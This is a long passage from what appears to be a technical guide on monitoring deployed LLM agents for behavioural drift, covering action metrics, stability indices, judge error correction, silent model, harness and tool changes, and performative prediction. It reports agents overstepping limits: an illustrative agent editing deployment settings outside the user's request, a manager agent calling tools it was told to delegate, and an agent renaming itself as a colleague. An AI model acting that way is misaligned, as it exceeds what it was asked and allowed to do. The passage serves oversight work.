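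These figures also leave out disagreement about which quotes to label. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, and a person each choose and label their own quotes in the same 56 steps. Even for the ten top-level actions, the kappa was only 0.30. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11, while the person found uses of memory in 13 steps and the model in none. The sample is small, but an operator who wants to use Act·ONOMY should run a similar check first and, for now, use only the top-level actions.

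### From categories to numbers

The simplest measures are counts. In the log above, 3 of 7 tool calls are modifications (43%) and 2 of 7 return errors (29%).

Counts ignore order. One way to include it is to look at the transitions between consecutive actions. The log has six: one from exploration to modification, three from modification to test, and two from test back to modification. If $p_k$ is the share of transitions of kind $k$, their entropy is

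$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 when all transitions are of one kind and grows as they become more varied. Here the shares are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, so $H$ is 1.46 bits. A run with six transitions can't exceed 2.58 bits, however varied it is, so it makes sense to compare entropies only between runs of similar length.

A graph shows when the agent returns to something it has done before. Ma and colleagues label each step with its category, whether it follows an error, and which third of the run it falls in. They treat each pair of consecutive labels as a node. If we ignore the thirds, the log has six such pairs, and the last two repeat earlier ones. The revisit rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%, because the agent went back and forth between editing and testing after an error.

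*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) defines a more detailed graph called Graphectory. Each distinct action is a node, temporal edges connect actions in the order the agent took them, and structural edges show how the agent navigated the problem. If both edits of `dates.py` count as the same action, the log gives four nodes and six temporal edges. These graphs can be too detailed to compare across agents, so the paper also reduces each one to a compact, readable string. A later tool, *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), summarises how often the agents in a collection move from one phase of work to another.

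Embeddings let the operator compare messages without sorting them into categories. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. The operator can then track how far the agent's messages move from its earlier ones, which may reveal a change that nobody thought to look for. However, the distance also grows when users start asking about new subjects, and it doesn't show what has changed.

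Outcome measures record what the run achieved. In this log the tests pass, so a monitor of test results would count the run as a success. But the agent also changed the deployment settings, so the session scores 1 for out-of-scope changes. The category counts and transition measures would not reveal the out-of-scope change, because steps 4 and 6 are both modifications that follow a failed test. To detect it, the operator has to compare the path of each changed file with the user's request.

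To compare two periods or two agents, the operator can calculate the distance between their distributions of actions, $P$ and $Q$. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues used it on Act·ONOMY profiles of three agents. Taking 25 trajectories at a time, they found typical distances of 0.06 to 0.07 between samples from the same agent and 0.15 to 0.24 between different agents.

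The profiles are clearly repeatable, but the differences between them don't come from the agents alone. One of the three agents solved maths word problems while the other two repaired software. None of the 100 tasks sampled for HyperAgent, one of the software agents, appears in its list of solved tasks. Some of the distance between profiles must therefore come from the different tasks, and some may come from how often the agents succeeded.

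Process mining, a technique for reconstructing business processes from event logs, combines many runs into one graph. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a calculator application 290 times on the same sum. They listed the agent, tool, time and run for each tool call in a table, then used it to graph the paths the runs took. A manager agent had instructions to delegate the arithmetic and never call the tools, but it called them itself in most runs. The researchers therefore recommended explicitly giving that agent an empty list of tools.

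They also give a rule for how many runs are needed to reveal a rare path. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path that a share $p$ of runs take, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy $(1-p)^n < 0.05$. For example, 290 runs are enough for a path taken in slightly more than 1% of runs. The rule assumes that runs are independent and start from the same input, which is rarely true of real sessions.

### The Agent Stability Index

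*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures in four groups of three. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the measures in each group, then combines the group averages using weights. It compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The last column of this table is calculated from the formula.

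| Group | Components | Weight | Index if the group falls from 1 to 0 and the others stay at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Similarity of outputs; similarity of reasoning; calibration of confidence | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tool usage | Choice of tools; order of tools; arguments | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Coordination between agents | Agreement; messages per handoff; keeping to roles | 0.25 | 0.75 |
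| Behavioural boundaries | Output length; new kinds of error; human intervention | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Three of the four groups could drop to zero, one at a time, without triggering the alarm. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet it accounts for only a third of the last group, so its worst possible value would lower the index only from 1 to 0.93. An improvement in one component can also cancel out a decline in another. Because the index measures stability, correcting an agent's bad behaviour could lower it.

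Rath states the weights without deriving them from data. Rath also doesn't explain how to put quantities as different as a chi-squared statistic and an edit distance on the same scale from 0 to 1, though the scaling method affects the index as much as the weights do.

Rath simulated all 847 workflows, although the limitations section describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services". The main finding, that task success falls by 42% in drifting systems, therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence about deployed agents. Rath also reports that drifting systems need about three times as much human intervention. But the paper defines drifting systems by a low score on the index, which includes human intervention, so some of that association follows from the definition.

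The 12 components are still a useful list of things to consider. An operator is better off plotting the relevant ones separately to see which one changed, with an alarm rule that accounts for watching several at once.

### Do measures carry over between systems?

A precise measure may still mean different things for different agents. Ma and colleagues tested this on 64,380 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The runs came from 126 configurations, each pairing one model with one harness. For each configuration, they calculated how strongly each measure was associated with solving the problem.

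Runs with more errors were more likely to succeed in 48 configurations and less likely to succeed in 47. An error can be a sign that the agent is stuck, or that it is testing its work thoroughly. Sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation between configurations. This is stronger evidence that the link between errors and success differs between configurations than the even split, which would also appear if errors were unrelated to success in all of them. Running a test after a modification was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

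Some measures were more consistent. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations and with failure in only 4, and revisiting earlier patterns was almost always associated with failure. But harder tasks take more steps, as Bouzenia and Pradel note, so a rise in average run length could mean that users are assigning harder tasks.

The harness seems to matter a great deal, though not always more than the model does. When Ma and colleagues held the model fixed, every measure of action they tested differed significantly between harnesses. The harness also accounted for 64% of the variation between configurations in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model family. These figures overstate the gap, because there were 43 harnesses and only six model families. With that many groups, even randomly shuffled harness labels accounted for 33% of the variation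 on average across the measures. For 6 of the 13 continuous measures, the real harness labels explained the variation no better than shuffled ones. Among configurations with long, exploratory runs, the most relevant to long-running agents, the model usually made more difference than the harness.

Zhao and colleagues instead looked for measures that reveal the model regardless of the harness and task. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and converted them to ATIF. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses. They excluded runs with several agents or branches, so the results may not apply to agents that use subagents.

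For each of 318 measures of actions and language, they fitted the model

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from each trajectory's value $y_i$. They then kept a measure only if it passed three tests. It had to be repeatable for the same model on the same kind of task (179 measures passed), rank models similarly across tasks (118 remained) and differ enough between models (79 remained). From these, the researchers derived six traits, such as how "planful" a model is, meaning how consistently it states what it will do next.

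Both studies find that raw measures mix the effects of the model with those of its surroundings, and that many measures don't carry over. Ma and colleagues emphasise the harness, while Zhao and colleagues find stable traits in the model. These findings can both be true. Zhao and colleagues removed the average effect of each harness before looking for traits, so they can't show that models matter more than harnesses. Even after that adjustment, the model explained at most 36% of the variation in any of the 31 action measures that passed, and the rest was variation between runs of the same model. The adjustment assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If a harness makes one model plan more and another plan less, subtracting an average won't remove the effect.

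The findings on variety conflict more sharply. Ma and colleagues found that successful runs had less varied transitions in 106 of 119 configurations. Zhao and colleagues found that planful models, whose steps mix more kinds of behaviour, tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.38. But Ma and colleagues compared runs within a configuration and counted tool actions, while Zhao and colleagues compared models with each other and counted Act·ONOMY labels. A capable model might mix planning and checking throughout its work and still move between tool actions in less varied ways on the tasks it solves. GPT-OSS-120B, which found planning twice as often as the human did, may also have based its labels partly on how a model writes.

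Operators can most safely compare an agent with its own past behaviour in the same harness. Thresholds from another system are a poor guide, and a harness update is a reason to recheck what each measure means.

### How labelling errors distort a rate

Even a well-chosen measure depends on correct labels. Suppose the operator in the running example uses a judge to decide whether a session contains an out-of-scope change. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of affected sessions that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of unaffected sessions that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is $p$, the apparent rate is

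$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

With a true rate of 1.4%, a small fall in specificity makes a large difference.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected sessions flagged (sensitivity 80%) | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Unaffected sessions flagged | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Apparent rate | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The apparent rate rises by almost a quarter even though the agent has not changed. False flags have this large an effect because there are 70 unaffected sessions for every affected one. Labelling errors also make real changes look smaller. If the true rate doubled to 2.8% while specificity stayed at 99%, the apparent rate would rise only from 2.1% to 3.2%.

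Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

With an apparent rate of 2.1%, sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99%, the formula returns the true rate of 1.4%, but it works only if the error rates are current. If specificity has fallen to 98.5% and the operator still uses 99%, the formula gives 2.0%, and the agent seems to have become much worse. Specificity can fall in this way when the judge changes.

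Estimating specificity precisely enough takes a lot of work. If people check 1,000 unaffected sessions and find that the judge classified 99% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.1%, even if everything else were known exactly. Narrowing the margin to 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,000 sessions. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because only about three of the roughly 979 sessions the judge doesn't flag each day are affected.

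Specificity can also fall when the share of long sessions rises, even if the judge stays the same, because a long session gives the judge more chances to raise a false flag. Suppose specificity is 99.5% on short sessions and 97% on long ones. If 20% of sessions are long, overall specificity is 99%. If 40% are long, it is 98.5%. The operator should estimate error rates separately for short and long sessions, and correct each group's results before combining them.

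## Listing what changes outside the agent

When long sessions doubled in the running example, the share of affected sessions rose from 1.4% to 2.3% although the agent behaved as before. Before choosing any statistic, the operator should list what else could change the scores. One way is to go through a logged session step by step and note everything a person or company could alter. For the date-parser session, that includes the model the provider serves, the harness and its instructions, the tools, the contents of the code project and the user's request. The operator then writes down how fast each item changes, whether anyone announces the changes, and which measures they would affect.

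| What changes | How fast | Announced? | Measures it disturbs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind a name | Abruptly, up to a few times a year | New releases yes, other changes often not | Length of replies, choice of tools, success |
| Harness and prompts | Abruptly, sometimes daily | In release notes, except for bugs | Calls per turn, repeated actions |
| Tools | Abruptly for one tool, gradually across many | Seldom | Tool errors, steps per task |
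| Data that tools return | Continuously, with occasional jumps | Almost never | Values in results, later actions |
| Users and tasks | Gradually, with weekly cycles | Only if the operator knows the customer | Task mix, session length |

A list like this is necessary because ordinary change control misses a provider's model release. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for detecting drift in agents, explains that the release is not a change event inside the customer's organisation.

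### Inputs, responses and timing

For each item on the list, the operator should note whether a change would alter the agent's inputs or how the agent responds to the same inputs. For example, an increase in the share of long tasks alters the inputs, while a new model may respond differently to the same ones.

A harness edit, such as a new standing instruction, changes the model's input, but a user who sends the same request as yesterday sees a changed response. It makes sense for the operator to take the user's view and treat the edit as a change in the agent's response, because users receive the model and harness together.

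Changes also differ in timing. An abrupt change happens at one moment. For example, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A gradual change has no clear start, as when users slowly learn to give an agent longer tasks. A recurring change returns to an earlier state, as when users alternate between weekday work and weekend hobby projects.

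### The model behind an unchanged name

In an early study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Half the numbers were prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so it scored close to 50%. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months. The questions were identical, so the differences came from how the models responded. But the two versions were separately dated releases, so the study doesn't show that a model can change under one dated name.

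Later researchers looked for such changes directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model served by one provider. They asked for one token of output and recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. For each of the $n$ tokens they observed, they compared the average log probability $\bar{a}_i$ in two adjacent windows of 24 samples:

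$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

The researchers flagged a change when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter return log probabilities.

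The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It finds prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. Even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two replies stops appearing. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate isn't evidence that silent changes have become more common.

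Choosing a dated model name doesn't keep everything behind it constant. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 "fingerprints", codes that OpenAI returned to identify the server configuration behind each reply. Even the most stable dated name produced 37 different fingerprints in two months. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers. Since log probability tracking had found no changes at OpenAI in 2025, many new fingerprints may reflect changes that have little effect on behaviour, and an alarm for each one would be useless.

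A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers use different settings, such as how random the output is, and a test against a single reference can mistake these differences for a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch of replies, then counts those that are still very surprising for the claimed model. With 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. When one request in ten went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It never detected the substitution in one case, where the substitute was the claimed model's previous release. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, so the method can't be used on closed models.

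These tests are cheap (14 cents per endpoint per year for hourly log probability tracking), but they can't show whether out-of-scope edits have become more likely. An operator can use them to decide when to run extra probe tasks.

A new model can also change a measure's readings without behaving better or worse. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared how models edit and read files in the same kind of harness. Claude Opus 4.7 used the harness's own edit command for 37.0% of recognised events, while GPT-5.5 used it for 0.5%. GPT-5.5 used Python scripts for 69.0%. A monitor that counted only the edit command would make GPT-5.5 appear to edit hardly anything.

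### Harness and prompt edits

Users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, while the API that serves the models was unaffected. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words.

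The changes started on different dates and reached different users, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the brevity instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Harnesses also change quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days. An operator that uses another company's harness should hold back automatic updates if possible.

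### New and altered tools

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which programs called MCP servers each offer one or more tools. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers on GitHub and the registry Smithery for *How are AI agents used?*. The number of tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

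Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into three groups: tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning, and "action" tools that modify their environment. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools for controlling browsers and computers. Action tools were only 36% of published tools, so the rise reflects which servers people downloaded.

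Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. But an installed tool may never run, and people can use remotely hosted tools without downloading them. The growth figures are also approximate, because Stein treated each tool as being as old as its server, even if developers added it later. Servers that disappeared before Stein collected the data are missing from it.

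Even so, this growth shows why a baseline built on a fixed list of tools becomes outdated. A complete list from January 2025 would cover less than 3% of the tools available 13 months later. Suppose the operator in the running example checks for out-of-scope changes only in calls to listed editing tools. If the agent gets a new browser tool and makes 30% of these changes through it, the monitor will count about 10 affected sessions a day instead of 14, and the agent will appear to have improved. The operator can avoid this by classifying calls by their effect and tracking the share of calls to unlisted tools.

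The tools an agent already uses can change even if its operator installs no new ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In weekly tests of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. An operator who relies on many such servers would see a gradual decline, but would see an abrupt failure if they relied on only one.

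Few of these changes are announced. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About 40.6% had changed silently at some point, though that figure includes harmless rewording of descriptions. The study also found that 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the operator has to save them. According to *SchemaCaps* (2026), the code editor VS Code keeps a user's approval of a tool even after the tool's definition changes, because it identifies the tool by name.

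A change outside the agent can alter what a tool call does without altering the logged call. In an experiment in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), an agent left the recipient blank in a tool call, and the tool's default recipient changed while the call waited for permission. All 12 delayed calls used the new default, although their arguments had not changed.

Changes to tools usually make the agent's work harder. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers in realistic ways. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools lowered the scores, while removing unneeded ones made little difference. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with experience of the old version can do worse than agents without that experience.

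A change in the environment may disturb an agent's behaviour only briefly. Across 20 models in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the average number of tool rounds per task rose from 10.72 to 12.70 on the first task after a change. By the fourth task it had fallen to 11.21, so a monthly average could easily hide the rise.

### Tool data and users' tasks

A tool can stay the same while the data it returns changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical tool calls over 77 days. Seven tools returned different results, although every server still reported its original version number. Another tool's output changed because the researchers' own computer had changed, so the log should also cover the machine that runs the checks.

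Some data changes are abrupt. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a data source silently switched from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). A monitoring agent noticed the switch because the distribution of values had shifted. The operator can detect such changes by recording the range of important values and by repeating a few harmless read-only calls every day.

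Users rarely announce that their work has changed, but the operator may know about new customers, holidays and price changes. To measure the task mix, the operator should classify each task by the user's request and the files present at the start. Classifying tasks by the number of tool calls would confuse changes in the tasks with changes in the agent. If a new model took 160 calls to do what used to take 10, users would seem to have brought longer tasks.

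### Tests in controlled environments

Several things often change at once in live use, so researchers have tried varying them separately. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models play a game on a small grid. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby squares, some of them wrongly. Hazards spread, the rules of movement shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50, and the agent's actions become less reliable every 100.

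With all the disturbances switched on, the best model won 50% of games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. The researchers then varied four disturbances one at a time, with only five games per setting. Spreading hazards generally did the most harm. Moderate noise sometimes helped, and GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this did some of its exploring for it. Three wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, so these differences could be due to chance.

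A statistical model fitted to all the games also linked losses to the agent's starting distance from the door, which reflects difficulty rather than change. It predicted wins and losses correctly only about 60% of the time. The experiments provide even less evidence about changes in the agent's own abilities. Apart from one model that almost never won, successful games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, so many ended before the first change in abilities at step 100.

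Games like this are useful because the researchers know exactly what changed and when. But the games have no users or real tools, and their changes follow a timetable, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much harm a change will do in deployment. Liu and colleagues' rewritten tools are a closer substitute for deployment, but they are also simulated.

### The change log

The operator should record every known change in one dated log, alongside the sessions. Each entry should give the old and new versions, the sessions affected, when the change started and ended, and when the operator learned of it. It should also state whether the inputs or the response changed, and which measures the operator expects the change to affect. Writing down that expectation before looking at the scores makes it harder to fit an explanation to an alarm afterwards.

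The three changes to Claude Code in 2026 could have produced these entries. The dates and affected sessions come from Anthropic, and the last column is illustrative. All three are changes in response.

| In force | Change | Sessions affected | Measures expected to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the default | Time per turn, task success |
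| 26 March to 10 April | Bug deletes earlier reasoning on every turn | Same models, after an hour's idleness | Repeated actions, odd tool choices |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write less | Same models and Opus 4.7 | Length of text, code quality |

The first two overlapped for almost two weeks. With a record of the affected sessions, the operator could compare sessions that had been idle with those that had not, to help separate the causes after an alarm.

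People can enter only the changes they know about, so software should add a daily snapshot of the model name returned by the provider, the harness version, the instructions and tool definitions, the results of the repeated read-only calls, and the task mix. Any difference from the previous day becomes a new entry, marked with the time of the last unchanged snapshot because the change could have happened at any point after it. Gradual changes may be too small to notice from one day to the next, so they need a comparison with a much older snapshot. The log should also include updates to the judge and the log parser, which can change the scores even if nothing else has changed.

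## Accounting for changes the agent causes itself

A change log covers changes made by other people and companies. The agent also makes changes, and these affect its work later in the same run or in another session. If the agent in the running example rewrites the deployment settings on Monday, a session on Tuesday may spend forty steps on a failed deployment. Tuesday's task would look harder in the log because of the agent's own earlier change.

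### How an agent's actions reach its later data

An agent can change the files and accounts it works with. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor that counts actions would show the agent waiting for over 80% of the run's 98 actions, although almost all of that waiting followed from two early mistakes.

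Long gaps between an error and its visible symptom seem to be common in failed runs. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample has no successful runs, so it can't show how often an early error does no harm.

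Mistakes also stay in the agent's context. Comparing runs with and without errors can't show whether this matters, because hard tasks cause both more errors and more failures. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) therefore used matched interventions in ALFWorld, a simulated household, to isolate a causal effect of keeping failed interactions in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed runs, in which about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% on general research questions resembled cases where earlier errors had led to new ones. These estimates are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

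An agent that draws lessons from its stored runs can carry errors into later sessions, because it may infer a rule that leads it to repeat an old mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Agents also influence people and other agents. A user whose first few tasks go well may give the agent longer ones. If a parent agent starts writing vaguer task descriptions, its subagents may make more errors even though they haven't changed. The monitor can also affect the data by stopping a run, blocking a tool call or adding a warning to the context.

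### Why the data shift even in a fixed environment

Let $s$ be the agent's situation at a step, including its context and the files it can reach. The agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is its policy, and the environment then moves to situation $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. If $d_t(s)$ is the share of runs in situation $s$ at step $t$, then

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s d_t(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

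The right-hand side contains the policy, so a change in policy alters the situations the agent meets later, even if $P$ never changes. For example, a model update that changes the agent's responses will also change its later prompts and histories.

The simplest case has two situations, working and stuck. Suppose a working agent gets stuck with probability $g = 0.05$ per step and a stuck agent recovers with probability $r = 0.45$. In the long run, agents must get stuck as often as they recover. If $p$ is the share of steps on which the agent is stuck, then $(1-p)g = pr$, which gives

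$$p = \frac{g}{g+r} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.45} = 10\%.$$

If recovery falls to 0.20, the share doubles to $0.05/0.25 = 20\%$. The last row of this table assumes that 5% of tool calls fail while the agent is working and 50% while it is stuck.

| | Recovery 0.45 | Recovery 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps stuck | 10% | 20% |
| Average length of a stuck spell | 2.2 steps | 5 steps |
| New stuck spells per 100 steps | 4.5 | 4.0 |
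| Tool calls that fail | 9.5% | 14% |

An operator who counted only the times an agent got stuck would see a slight improvement, because an agent that is already stuck can't get stuck again. Tracking the chance of getting stuck and the chance of recovering separately is more informative.

Adjusting for the task mix could also hide the problem. If the operator treated "stuck" as a kind of task and compared failure rates within each kind, the rates would be 5% and 50% both before and after, so the agent would appear unchanged. Classifying tasks by the user's request and the starting files avoids this. In a shared code project, though, the agent may have written those files in earlier sessions, so it makes sense to record which ones the agent last changed.

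The shift takes several steps to appear, so an operator who looked only at very short runs would hardly notice it. If every run starts in the working state, the share of runs that are stuck after $t$ steps is $p\,[1-(1-g-r)^t]$. After one step, this share is 5% at either recovery rate. After five steps, it is 9.7% with the higher recovery rate and 15.3% with the lower one. After twenty, it is 10.0% and 19.9%, respectively.

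The probability that a real agent recovers from an error varies. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of an earlier and a later error. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors that were of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of those that were of a different type. This could mean that agents learn from a recovery, or that some types of error are easy to fix every time.

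In the same study, across 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to fix, so recovery may not explain the whole gap. But runs with partial recovery succeeded no more often than runs with none, so the share of runs that end with an unresolved error is probably a better measure than the share of errors fixed.

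### Performative prediction

A branch of machine-learning theory deals with predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. A high estimate leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes this effect with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$.

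A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss, or prediction error, of model $\theta$ on data point $Z$, a stable model satisfies

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

In one of the paper's examples, a feature $X$ is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that an outcome will occur with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, but the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Retraining to minimise squared error replaces $\theta$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. If $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\theta$ starts at 0, the next values are 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222, and they settle at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.2222$. Retraining therefore doesn't reach $\theta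 = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$, which would give the lowest error on the data that the model itself produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, with constant $\beta$, and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$. The data must also respond only weakly to the model:

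$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert_2, \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $W_1$ measures the distance between two distributions. If any condition fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, there is no guarantee of convergence.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome flips when $\theta$ crosses a threshold, and retraining makes $\theta$ alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An operator could create a similar cycle by requiring human approval for edits whenever last week's rate of unwanted edits was above 1%. The rate would fall, the operator would lift the requirement, and the rate would rise again.

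To apply the theory to an agent, let $\theta$ stand for the model and harness together, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of sessions they produce. The assumption that the same $\theta$ always produces the same distribution fails most clearly, since after 100 days an unchanged agent may be working in a project full of its own code and notes. Sessions that share those files also aren't independent draws from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. A small change to $\theta$ may change the distribution a lot, since one new permission can affect thousands of sessions. The theory also assumes that updates minimise a strongly convex loss, which isn't true when an operator rewrites instructions after complaints.

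Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the response depends on the population's current state as well as on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution map vary over time, which allows for outside changes.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) contains the most general results. It studies "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. These methods produce a stable sequence of models even if the data depend arbitrarily on every model deployed so far. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have done noticeably better, on average, on the data that arrived. The data may never settle down, so an operator can't infer from these results that the rate of unwanted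 edits will be steady.

### Agents that keep records of past tasks

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* shows how an agent's own records affect its later behaviour. The benchmark has 18 simulated applications, including a file store, a cinema booking system and a clinical records system. Twenty models each did 352 tasks (7,040 in total), in streams of 16 to 32 per application. They kept their memory, saved skills and searchable history between tasks. The models also did the same tasks with these records cleared each time. Both streams started from the same state, but an agent's changes to an application carried over to the next task, so the two streams could diverge.

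GPT-6 Astra scored 77.5 out of 100 on average with records and 25.9 without. Average scores with records rose over a stream, apart from setbacks when the application changed, while scores without records stayed low. An agent's performance can therefore be non-stationary even if its model and harness stay the same.

Models also differed widely in how often they consulted their records. Among the four that the paper compares in detail, lookups of past tasks ranged from 0.14 per task for GPT-5.4 to 6.41 for GPT-5.5, while calls to the applications stayed between 13.07 and 13.81. An operator who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and tracked only total tool calls could see a large rise, even though the agent was using the applications about as much as before. Counting calls to the environment, the history and the memory separately avoids this confusion.

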